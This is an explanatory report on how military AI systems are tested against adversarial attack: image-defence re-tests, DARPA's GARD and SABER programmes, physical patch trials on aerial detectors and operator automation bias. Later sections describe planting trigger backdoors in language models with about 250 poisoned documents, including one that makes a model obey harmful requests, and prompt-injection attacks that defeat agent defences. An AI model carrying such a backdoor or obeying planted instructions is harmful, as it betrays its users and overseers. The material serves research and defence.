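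By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive test by its own designers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen such defences and substantially reduced the claimed accuracy of all of them. They used only known tools, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. A common mistake among the designers was to reuse an adaptive attack built against an earlier defence. All but one group of designers acknowledged the result, and the remaining group did not reply. Tramèr and his colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field, but it is good evidence that a designer's own adaptive test is not enough.

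They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own attack. This is a problem for the automated red-teaming that the Pentagon wants in its evaluation harness. Automated attacks still expose many weak defences. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a re-test of more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack found that the original papers had often overstated robustness by more than ten percentage points.

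*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes a newer type of defence that misleads AutoAttack, an automated suite of attacks. The defended model has extra "dummy" classes beside the real ones. When the attack pushes a picture of a truck into a dummy class, it stops and counts this as a success, but the defence still treats the picture as a truck. A programme could use an automated suite to reject weak defences with little effort, then have a skilled human attacker test the rest.

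### DARPA's GARD programme

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage military research, issued a call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), for a four-year programme. Researchers were to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable, build defences against broad classes of attack, and create a testbed for evaluating defences in realistic scenarios. The work was to start with single sensors, then move to several sensors, and then to mixed types of sensor and defences that adapt. Each phase was to include at least one test in the physical world.

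DARPA defined its main measures with four accuracy figures:

- N is the accuracy without an attack or a defence.
- P is the accuracy under attack without a defence.
- B is the accuracy under attack with an existing baseline defence, such as adversarial training.
- M is the accuracy under attack with the new defence.

The first measure, which DARPA called the defense figure of merit (DFOM), is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence restores. The second, the defense improvement over baseline defense (DIBD), compares the gain with that of the baseline:

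DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

Suppose a truck classifier scores 90 per cent without an attack and 10 per cent under attack. Adversarial training raises the score under attack to 35 per cent, and a new defence raises it to 70. The DFOM is then 60/80 = 0.75 and the DIBD is 60/25 = 2.4. For images, DARPA wanted a DFOM above 0.3 and a DIBD above 1.3 in the first phase, 0.7 and 2 in the second, and 0.95 and 3 in the third. The new defence would meet the second pair of targets, but to meet the third, the classifier would need to score more than 86 per cent under attack.

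The final DIBD target for sound and video was 100, which is strange because even a defence that restored all the lost accuracy would score above 100 only if the baseline restored less than 1 per cent of it. If adversarial training restored 2 per cent, the same defence would score 50 and fail.

Both measures also depend on the attack. If a defence merely disables the attack, as in the rounding example, M will be too high and both scores will look excellent. GARD used only published attacks, and its research teams were not allowed to develop new ones. This need not have been a serious weakness if the attacks had been tuned to each defence, as Tramèr and his colleagues did with known tools. Under the call for proposals, however, the testbed's builders were to adapt attacks to each scenario.

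DARPA excluded military datasets and attacks on military systems from GARD because the programme was basic research. A good GARD score would therefore not have shown that a defence works on drone footage of camouflaged trucks.

### What GARD left behind

DARPA (2021) announced the public release of four sets of tools. One of them, Armory, is a software testbed that runs a defence against known attacks in fixed scenarios, so that other researchers can repeat the test. It takes many of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library that covers evasion, poisoning and extraction. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, IBM started the toolbox before the GARD programme, which then extended it.

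The third release, Adversarial Patches Rearranged In COnText (APRICOT), is a dataset for testing object detectors against physical patches. The fourth, from Google Research, is a collection of deliberately broken defences called "test dummies". Engineers practise finding the faults in them, a skill the designers of the thirteen defences had lacked.

To test the truck detector, a team could run attacks from the toolbox through Armory and repeat the same test after each retraining. It would have to supply its own military images and define its own scenario.

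The Pentagon had requested $10 million for the programme in fiscal 2024, when it was due to end. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reported that some of the tools had gone to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes AI across the Pentagon and could adapt them to military uses. Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against noise patterns and physical attacks. The article gives no measurements to support this, and DARPA's programme page, *GARD*, does not report how the defences scored against the original targets.

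The clearest sign of continuing use comes from outside the Pentagon. *Auto-ART*, published in April 2026, cites the toolbox as a source of ready-made attacks and defences. DARPA's page lists all four releases as available, but that does not show that people use them. DefenseScoop does not name any military system that the Pentagon's AI office tested with the tools it received. The tools were built when the main concern was images, sound and video, so they would not by themselves fill the gap that War on the Rocks later found in the Pentagon's ability to benchmark language models independently.

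### How far adversarial training has come

Adversarial training held up in the 2018 re-test and has improved since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of models tested with AutoAttack. The table gives the paper's figures for the most robust model in each category and the best clean accuracy of any undefended model.

| Data and attack budget | Best undefended model, clean | Most robust model, clean | Most robust model, under attack |
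|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 99.5% | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ of 8/255 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, L∞ of 4/255 | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy has thus risen from 47 per cent in 2018 to 75 per cent, although AutoAttack is a harder test than the one used in 2018. CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, remains much harder. On ImageNet, the network designs that Bunzel compared had a median accuracy of 83 per cent on clean images. If an undefended network achieves that accuracy and scores zero under attack, the best defended model has a DFOM of roughly 62/83, or 0.75. GARD's final target was 0.95, though its scenarios were different.

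The loss of clean accuracy in the table comes partly from older network designs. To isolate the effect of adversarial training, Bunzel also compared defended models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design. In this comparison, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points on average, depending on the category. Only two defended models were more accurate than their undefended counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. The averages are approximate because he used a related design for about half of the models, where nobody had published a figure for the exact one. A contractor who offers a robust detector should state the same network's clean accuracy without adversarial training.

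The newest model in Bunzel's 2026 review dates from 2024. This may mean that progress has slowed, or only that researchers have stopped submitting models to the leaderboard. The 2025 results here suggest small gains. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025), which cleans images before the network classifies them, reports improvements of 0.4 to 1.8 points over the next-best method on the same three collections.

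Larger models and more data will probably not close the gap. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness on CIFAR-10 grows with both. Their best model reached 74 per cent, and they predicted that further growth would be slow and would level off at about 90 per cent. After showing people the altered images that had fooled the model, they estimated that human performance would also level off near 90 per cent. This is because the attack had changed some images so much that the original label no longer fitted, so some of the model's recorded errors are not really errors.

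A robust model does not necessarily classify images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reaches this conclusion from tests on adversarially trained ImageNet models, including 17 from a leaderboard. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training scales poorly to large models and does not protect against kinds of attack not used in training.

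### Overhead images, radar and radio

All of these scores come from everyday photographs. DARPA warned in 2019 that a narrow focus on images left systems that use sound, laser ranging or radio signals unprotected. GARD planned to add infrared or depth images in its later phases, but sensors specific to the US military were not its focus. Another reason for caution is that defences that worked on images mostly did poorly in the network security experiments that Shipp and colleagues cited.

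An attack budget does not transfer easily between sensors. In a satellite image at half a metre per pixel, a truck measuring 7 by 2.5 metres covers only about 70 pixels, and the budget might limit how many of those the enemy can alter. For a radio classifier, a natural budget is the power of the enemy's interference relative to that of the received signal. For radar, it could be the number and size of the reflectors on a vehicle. A team that uses such sensors needs its own data, budget and baseline, and cannot rely on an ImageNet score instead.

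### The 250-document experiment

In the experiments described so far, the attacker targets a finished model. An enemy who can poison the training data, by tampering with it, may not need to attack the finished model. Language models are exposed to poisoning because developers train them on text from the public web. Researchers used to express the size of a poisoning attack as a share of the training data, which suggested that attacks on large models would be impractical.

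Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with three runs of each set-up. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and larger models received more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) for the largest. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish to the training text.

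The backdoor worked at every model size tested with 250 documents, but failed with 100. The backdoored models wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish. The trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, by more than 200, when an increase of 50 already meant noticeable damage.

The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. An earlier experiment assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1 per cent, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. A requirement that caps the share of bad data therefore gives little protection. If a supplier guarantees that 99.99 per cent of 260 billion tokens are clean, the rest could still include about 15,000 such documents.

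Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They further trained an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They also fine-tuned the finished models Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. In both experiments, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. For the Llama model, even a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference.

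The fine-tuning result shows that backdoors can do more than produce nonsense. But the attacker in that experiment had access to the smaller dataset that developers use at the end of training, and whether an enemy could get at that data is less well studied. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in the original training text survive realistic safety training, though the language-switching backdoor weakened when training continued on clean text. They also left open whether more complex behaviour, such as an agent taking harmful actions in certain situations, needs more documents. An instruction to leave one sector out of an intelligence summary would be closer to that kind of behaviour than to gibberish.

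The experiment that used 250 documents to plant a backdoor in language models tested models of up to 13 billion parameters. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's collection and filtering. The results therefore do not support ExecutiveGov's claim, in an article promoting a defence conference, that attackers need only post 250 documents online to plant a backdoor in a language model "of any size".

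### Prompt injection against agents

An enemy can also attack a language model by planting instructions in the material it reads during use. The danger is greater when the model works as an agent, a program that can send messages or change files without a person performing each step. Experimenters measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the planted instruction.

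Re-tests of language-model defences have given similar results to the image re-tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's restrictions). The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, often using fixed lists of known attacks. The re-test used automated search methods that adapted to each defence, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences then failed more than 90 per cent of the time.

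Two of the defences are designed to keep the model focused on the user's task. One marks which text to trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents, a fixed list of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 per cent of the time. Attacks found by an adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Human participants found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

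Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and chose the most promising method for each defence. They wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how many resources that would take. A private fraudster might give up sooner, but a state's intelligence service has the computers and staff to continue.

Papers on newer defences report better results against stronger attackers. *CausalArmor* (2026) tested agents in DoomArena, a simulation in which the attacker can read the conversation and tailor the planted instructions to it. The figures below are for Google's Gemini-3-Pro.

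| Defence | Usefulness on legitimate tasks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 88.9% |
| Repeating the user's request | 65.0% | 72.7% |
| PiGuard, a filter | 55.1% | 5.6% |
| CausalArmor | 71.0% | 3.7% |

The filter stops most attacks but also makes the agent much less useful. A requirement must therefore also set a pass mark for legitimate tasks, since an agent that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero. *CausalArmor* seems to avoid most of this loss of usefulness, but its figures come from its own designers. An attacker who adapts to a conversation may also not have searched for a weakness in the defence. Given the earlier re-tests, the 3.7 per cent figure should count as provisional until outsiders have tried to break the defence.

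Even if the figure of 3.65 per cent holds, it may be too high for military use. Suppose a headquarters uses such an agent to summarise captured documents and the enemy has planted instructions in 20 of them. If each attempt succeeds independently at that rate, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9635²⁰, or about 52 per cent.

Some designers now train defences against attacks that adapt. *WARD* (2026) describes a guard for agents that browse the web. A program keeps rewriting malicious instructions until they get past the guard, and the guard then trains on those that succeeded. This is adversarial training applied to text, and it may have the same limitation, because a human enemy may think of attacks that the program did not find.

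### Whether tiny changes matter to a real enemy

Many people who work on practical security doubt the value of the image benchmarks. A soldier hiding a truck from a drone can cover a door with a panel, park under a tree or smear the truck with mud, but he cannot change every pixel value in the drone's image by 4/255 of the brightness range, the kind of change these benchmarks test. DARPA made a related complaint on its GARD page, calling many measures of robustness simplistic and possibly irrelevant to security.

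The usual reply is that the benchmarks give a lower bound on a model's weakness. If a search finds damaging changes for 30 per cent of the images, then at least 30 per cent are vulnerable within that budget. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, because an attacker has to find only one that does.

This reply holds for an enemy who can edit the digital image, perhaps after breaking into the link between the camera and the detector. It is weaker for a soldier who paints a truck. He can make larger changes than those in the benchmark, but he cannot reproduce the benchmark's changes, because he cannot control every pixel and the light and viewing angle keep changing. A detector could therefore fail the benchmark and still recognise painted trucks. Because training against one kind of change gives only limited protection against others, a detector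 could also miss painted trucks after doing well on the benchmark.

Digital experiments are more reliable for comparisons. Engineers can test two detectors against the same strong attacks, with the same attack budget, to learn which resists them better. They can also check whether compression has weakened a model. Suppose a detector's robust accuracy on 10,000 stored images falls from 60 per cent to 52 per cent after engineers shrink it to fit the drone. Sampling error on that many images is only about one percentage point, so the engineers would know before the first flight that the loss is real, though not how many disguised trucks either version would find in the valley.

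## Physical trials and operational red teams

In a computer experiment, the attacker edits the image directly. To hide a real truck, a soldier has to print or paint a pattern and attach it to the truck, and the pattern must still fool the detector when a drone photographs it from the air. Researchers have tested such patterns on cars and scale models, and in 2026 DARPA began paying companies to attack autonomous military vehicles and drones in the field.

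### From the printer to the detector

Distance limits how much of a pattern a camera can record. An object of width w at distance d covers

f × w / d

pixels, where f is the camera's focal length expressed in pixels. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, simulated a drone camera with an f of 711. At 40 metres, it records a two-metre panel as about 36 pixels across. If the attacker designed the panel as a grid of 256 by 256 dots, each pixel blends about 50 dots, and the fine detail disappears. At 80 metres the panel is only 18 pixels across.

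The pattern looks squashed when viewed at an angle. A square panel on a roof looks square from directly above, but only half as deep from a drone 60 degrees off the vertical. Glare can hide part of the panel, while shade, haze and the camera's automatic exposure change its colours. Printing also changes the colours. When Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, the scanned colours were on average 46 per cent less saturated than those requested.

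Attackers allow for this by designing one pattern that works on average across many conditions. In the notation used earlier for adversarial training, they look for

max over δ of E [ L(θ, t(x, δ), y) ]

Here t places the pattern δ in the image x at a random distance and angle, with random lighting and printing errors. The average E now covers these conditions as well as the images. A digital attacker can instead compute a separate change for each image.

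Shrestha and colleagues measured how much this weakens the attack. They attacked a segmentation model, which labels each pixel instead of drawing boxes, using 24 simulated views from almost directly overhead. Patterns tailored to each view defeated the model in all 24, even when limited to printable colours. A single printable pattern designed for all vehicles and heights defeated it in ten. A soldier needs the single pattern because he doesn't know which view the drone will capture.

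Additional sensors can make the attack harder. A pattern that fools a colour camera will not necessarily fool a thermal camera, which records heat. Suppose a panel makes the colour detector miss 60 per cent of trucks while the thermal detector still finds 80 per cent, and that their errors are independent. If the system reports a truck when either detector finds one, it misses 0.6 × 0.2, or 12 per cent. If it reports a truck only when both find one, it misses 68 per cent. A threat model for a system with several sensors therefore has to include the rule for combining their detections.

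### Trials with printed patches

Shrestha and colleagues tested a two-metre roof decal on eleven models in a simulated city. They designed it with full access to one detector and one segmentation model. The test used 2,534 views of three vehicles from heights of 19 to 63 metres, and counted only views in which the model had detected the vehicle without a decal. For comparison, they put an ordinary decal of the same size on the same vehicles. The table gives the share of vehicles that six of the models still detected.

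| Model | Type | With an ordinary decal | With the printable attack decal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet (full access) | Detector | 96.6% | 94.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | Detector | 98.9% | 97.1% |
| FCOS | Detector | 95.1% | 94.7% |
| YOLOv8n | Detector | 96.3% | 95.9% |
| SegFormer-B0 (full access) | Segmentation | 99.9% | 87.3% |
| DeepLabv3-R101 | Segmentation | 82.7% | 23.2% |

The attack decal reduced the four detectors' performance hardly more than an ordinary decal did, which suggests that any object on the roof would have caused most of the losses. The attack did much more damage to some segmentation models, but it failed on large vehicles. On a box truck, the decal covered about 18 per cent of the roof, and SegFormer-B0 outlined the truck better with the decal than without it because the plain roof had few features for the model to recognise and the decal added some.

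The team then printed small decals, stuck them on die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from proportionally shorter distances, so that each model covered as many pixels as a real vehicle would at full distance. The decals never succeeded. Shrestha and colleagues calculated that the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3 per cent, which corresponds to 21 failures in 21 trials at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Their simulation had predicted 12.1 per cent. An attack with that success rate would fail 21 times in a row about 7 per cent of the time, so the trial casts doubt on the prediction but does not refute it. The trial also could not reproduce haze over 40 metres, because the camera was only inches or feet from the models.

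*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the older trial, which used full-size cars, as one of the first physical attacks on a car detector that works from overhead images. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) credits its table of physical results to Du and colleagues, so the two papers should count as one trial.

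The trial used three cars, with printed patches on the roof or on the ground around the car. Cameras filmed a side street from a building, about 40 metres up, and a drone filmed a car park from about 60 metres. Each result is the detector's average confidence with the patch divided by its average confidence without it, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack.

| Place and patch | Conditions | Confidence ratio |
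|---|---|---|
| Side street, on the roof | Sun or shade, parked or moving | 0.20 to 0.34 |
| Side street, around the car | Sun, parked | 0.43 and 0.75 |
| Car park, on the roof | Shade, parked | 0.21 |
| Car park, on the roof | Sun, parked | 0.51 and 0.75 |

If the detector normally gives a car a confidence of 0.9 and reports everything above 0.5, the ratio of 0.21 in the shade would lower the confidence to 0.19, and the detector would miss the car. The ratio of 0.75 in the sun would lower it only to 0.68, and the detector would still report the car. But these ratios are averages, so a detection rate cannot be calculated from them.

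In Woo and Lee's digital tests, patches around the car lowered the detector's confidence more than patches on the roof did, the opposite of the physical result. They suggest that a roof patch stays aligned with the car, while small errors in placement or viewpoint spoil a pattern on the ground. In the digital tests, the optimised roof patch cut the detector's average precision, a score that rewards finding cars and penalises false alarms, from 56 to 6 per cent, but a random patch also cut it to 20 per cent. The table of physical results does not include a random patch, so some of the effect in the street may have come from simply covering the roof.

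Shrestha and colleagues cite two other physical studies with similar results. In one, Hartnett and colleagues tested printed patches against overhead detectors and found the attack much harder than earlier work had implied. In the other, den Hollander and colleagues found that their patches for hiding vehicles became less effective with distance.

For the truck detector, these trials suggest that a printed panel alone is a modest threat to a modern detector that looks straight down. The evidence is weak, though, because the full-size trial used civilian cars and YOLOv3, an old detector, and neither trial involved netting, mud, a thermal camera or an enemy who could try again after a failure.

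### DARPA's SABER programme

DARPA set up its SABER programme because it considered laboratory tests of attacks on AI a poor guide to what would happen in war. The programme page, *SABER*, states that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the security risks of battlefield AI therefore remain largely unknown. The call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), gives two reasons for doubting laboratory results. Researchers usually assumed that the attacker could read the model's weights and edit its inputs, and they ignored movement, weather and the sensor's processing. DARPA treats the published success rates as an upper limit that real attacks may not reach.

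SABER is building a red team in which several companies develop attack techniques, one contractor combines them into a toolkit, and a government team plans and carries out the attacks. Other teams supply the systems under test. Unlike GARD, which developed defences, SABER does not aim to make those systems more robust, although the red team will share its findings with their developers.

The techniques fall into four groups: physical objects such as patches, adversarial machine learning, computer intrusion and electronic warfare. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages the programme, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model. His slides, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), mark eight places where an enemy could attack, including the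 terrain, the sensors, the training database and the link that carries data to the model.

The red team can combine techniques. For example, it might break into the store of training images and alter some of them, so that after the next retraining a vehicle drives badly in one kind of terrain but still does well on the test range. Taking over the steering directly does not count, because that would be an ordinary cyberattack and would not involve the AI.

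DARPA planned two exercises of nine months each.

| | Ground exercise | Air exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | Autonomous vehicle driving to a goal | Autonomous rotary-wing drone |
| Likely sensors | Optical and thermal cameras, GPS, laser ranging, radar | Optical and thermal cameras |
| What the red team tries to do | Reduce the average speed | Make reconnaissance and strike missions fail |

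Each exercise has four experiments, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first, the red team uses only existing tools, to set a baseline. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), each experiment lasts at least seven days and the red team must consider how its attacks affect several sensors. In a question in the same document, a bidder identifies the ground vehicle as one from RACER, DARPA's off-road autonomy programme, and DARPA does not correct this in its answer.

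The red team starts without passwords, planted backdoors or the model's weights, but according to the FAQ, the experiments will compare four levels of access: white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box", which presumably means an attacker who cannot query the model. This comparison could be SABER's most useful result. If attacks work only with white-box access, a commander should worry mainly about the enemy recovering a crashed drone, and could require the drone to erase its model. Erasing the model would not be enough if hidden-box attacks also work.

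### Measuring whether the mission fails

A benchmark measures how often a system gives wrong answers, while an operational red team tries to stop the system from completing its mission. A system can do badly on either test and well on the other. Suppose a panel hides a truck in 90 per cent of a drone's views of it, and the drone gets 20 independent views from different directions. The probability that the panel works every time is 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent, so the drone usually finds the truck and completes its mission despite a very poor benchmark score.

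Suppose an autonomous vehicle has to cover one kilometre at ten metres a second. The red team makes it detect five obstacles that do not exist, and it stops for 20 seconds at each. The journey takes 200 seconds instead of 100, so the average speed halves. If each false obstacle appears in only ten frames of a 30-frame-a-second video, the model is wrong on 50 of 6,000 frames, and its per-frame accuracy on a benchmark would still be above 99 per cent.

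The FAQ says that the measure will also account for decisions by the system's human supervisor. If that person notices that the obstacles are false and drives on, the same errors do less harm. An operational test can therefore reflect the benefit of a good operator or a second sensor, which a test of the model alone leaves out.

DARPA combines three quantities in a score called AI Red Team Effectiveness (ARTE):

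ARTE = 1 / (θP × P + θT × T + θC × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without attack, so it is 0.5 for the vehicle above. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between zero and one. The weights θ add up to one and depend on the operation. The programme's targets for the three later experiments are increases of 10, 20 and 40 per cent over the baseline.

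A weakness of the score is that a red team can raise it without doing more harm. Suppose the three weights are equal and the baseline attack has a P of 0.8, a T of 0.6 and a C of 0.6, giving an ARTE of 1.5. The team could reach the final target of 2.1 by cutting both T and C to 0.31 while the vehicle drove just as fast as before. Cheaper and faster attacks matter in war, but an official who wants to know whether a vehicle is safe to field needs P on its own.

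The comparison with the baseline also can't separate the effect of the new tools from the effect of practice. Bastian hypothesises that a red team with the new tools assesses systems better than one without them, but by month nine the team will also have had eight more months to get to know the vehicle. The published design does not include a second team that practises for just as long with the old tools, which would show how much of any improvement came from the new ones.

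### Contracts and progress

DARPA had told bidders to expect SABER to start in November 2025, but the first known contracts date from 1 February 2026. HigherGov (2026), a contract database, lists 51 bids and an award to BAE Systems of up to $3.9 million that runs until 31 January 2028. Lockheed Martin won $4.7 million on the same day, according to the listing service BidPulsar. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The three awards total up to about $12.6 million.

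Counting from February, the ground experiments are scheduled for June, August and November 2026 and February 2027, and the air exercise for between March and November 2027. If DARPA has kept to this schedule, three of the four ground experiments are over, but it does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026. In mid-October, DARPA showed four RACER vehicles working together against simulated targets in Kentucky, but Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* mentions no attempt to deceive them.

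### Why there is so little field evidence

One explanation is that these attacks are impractical. The attacker needs a pattern that still works when printed, seen from a distance and in changing light, and rarely has the enemy's model to test it on. The null result with the scale models and the small effect on detectors in the simulation both fit this explanation. Armies also have little reason to compute a pattern when they can hide a truck under trees or a tarpaulin.

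The other explanation is that nobody has looked properly. *CBA* (2023), a paper on attacks that use the background around a target, called physical attacks on aerial detection "somewhat scarce". The Pentagon's manual already requires evasion attacks in live fire tests, but according to Bastian's slides, its future AI red teams have no adequate tools, test site or certification rules. DARPA was seeking bids for a programme to fill this gap, so it had an interest in stressing it, but the published trials are small enough to make the claim believable. War provides only partial evidence. Decoys and altered aircraft in Ukraine suggest that armies try to deceive sensors, but an army seldom learns whether an enemy missed because of software, a tired operator or bad weather.

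Current evidence favours the first explanation for a single printed patch seen from above. The support is much weaker for attacks that combine a patch with stolen model weights, poisoned training data or sensor interference, because hardly anyone has publicly tested those combinations.

A field trial could distinguish between the explanations by comparing missions with no disguise, with ordinary camouflage, and with an attack designed against the AI. If the designed attack caused no more failures than ordinary camouflage, even when the attackers had white-box access and several rounds to improve it, that would be strong evidence that such attacks are impractical against that system. If it caused many more failures when the attackers had little access, the earlier lack of evidence would have come from a lack of testing. Ordinary camouflage might also defeat the detector by itself, which would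 be a serious problem for the programme that patch research had not addressed.

Such a trial needs about 62 missions in each group, or 27 a day for a week, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 10 to 30 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Small drones could manage that, but a single ground vehicle on a long course probably could not. Even if SABER runs enough missions, outsiders may not see the figures, because much of the work is secret and participants need DARPA's approval before they publish.

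## Experiments with human operators

A fooled detector does harm only if the person who checks its alerts accepts the wrong ones. To find out when people do that, researchers give them a task with advice from a machine and plant errors in the advice. Because researchers decide who receives which advice, they can show what makes people accept or reject it, which is rarely possible with combat records. Many participants have been students or members of the public, but a US Navy experiment published in 2025 and a West Point experiment published in 2026 tested military personnel.

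### How researchers count reliance

In the simplest design, researchers assign people at random to work with or without advice. The two groups are then alike on average, so a large difference in their results must come from the advice. Alternatively, each person works both with and without advice, and the researchers vary the order so that practice does not improve the results of one condition more than the other.

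Researchers plant errors in the machine's recommendations because, if it were always right, they could not tell whether anyone was checking it. *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (2012) describes a typical procedure, in which participants chose which enemy targets to engage. They did 50 trials alone, then 50 with recommendations that were always right, and then 200 in which 40 recommendations were wrong. The researchers had told them that the machine was highly but not perfectly reliable.

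Researchers usually record accuracy and the time taken, and ask participants to rate their workload or trust. They measure over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations that a person accepts, and under-reliance as the share of correct ones that the person rejects.

Suppose an analyst sees 200 alerts, of which 160 are correct and 40 are false. She accepts 152 of the correct alerts and 16 of the false ones. Her under-reliance, the share of correct alerts she rejects, is 8/160, or 5 per cent. Her over-reliance, the share of false alerts she accepts, is 16/40, or 40 per cent. She judges 176 of the 200 alerts correctly, or 88 per cent, while a colleague who accepted every alert would score 80 per cent. Her overall accuracy therefore looks respectable despite her high over-reliance.

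The same behaviour can produce very different percentages because studies use different denominators. Some report accepted errors as a share of all the wrong advice, some as a share of all trials, and some look only at cases where the machine disagreed with the person.

### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. About 9,000 adults took part, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples covered only city dwellers.

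Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds, each with a limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. They gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. The advice was right or wrong at random. Combining these options gave eight conditions, and in a ninth the participant received no advice.

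Horowitz and Kahn measured how often people switched their answer. They also scored each person's AI background based on familiarity (having heard or read about AI), knowledge (two quiz questions) and experience (programming and using AI applications). The table gives the estimated chance of switching after advice from an AI.

| Measure of AI background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
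| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with a moderate background switched most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. The top end of the curve is uncertain because only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly.

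Switching is also an imperfect measure of over-reliance, because it includes people who rightly corrected a mistake. In a separate analysis of participants who had done poorly in practice, the share of switches that improved the answer rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. This is better evidence that knowledge of AI helps people to use it well.

Other factors had smaller or more predictable effects. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by 1.7 percentage points, and the harder rounds raised it by 3.5. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect practice scores.

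None of these results came from serving officers. Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a reasonable substitute, because fairly junior personnel would do such a task and there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public.

### Cadets and tired sonar operators

A later experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), tested that assumption. In May 2025, the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

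In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of the trials with AI advice and the public in 9.0 per cent. In trials where the advice was wrong, the figures were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The public got 52 per cent of practice answers right, compared with 77 per cent for the cadets. People who are already wrong cannot switch from a right answer to a wrong one, so the true gap in over-reliance may be wider.

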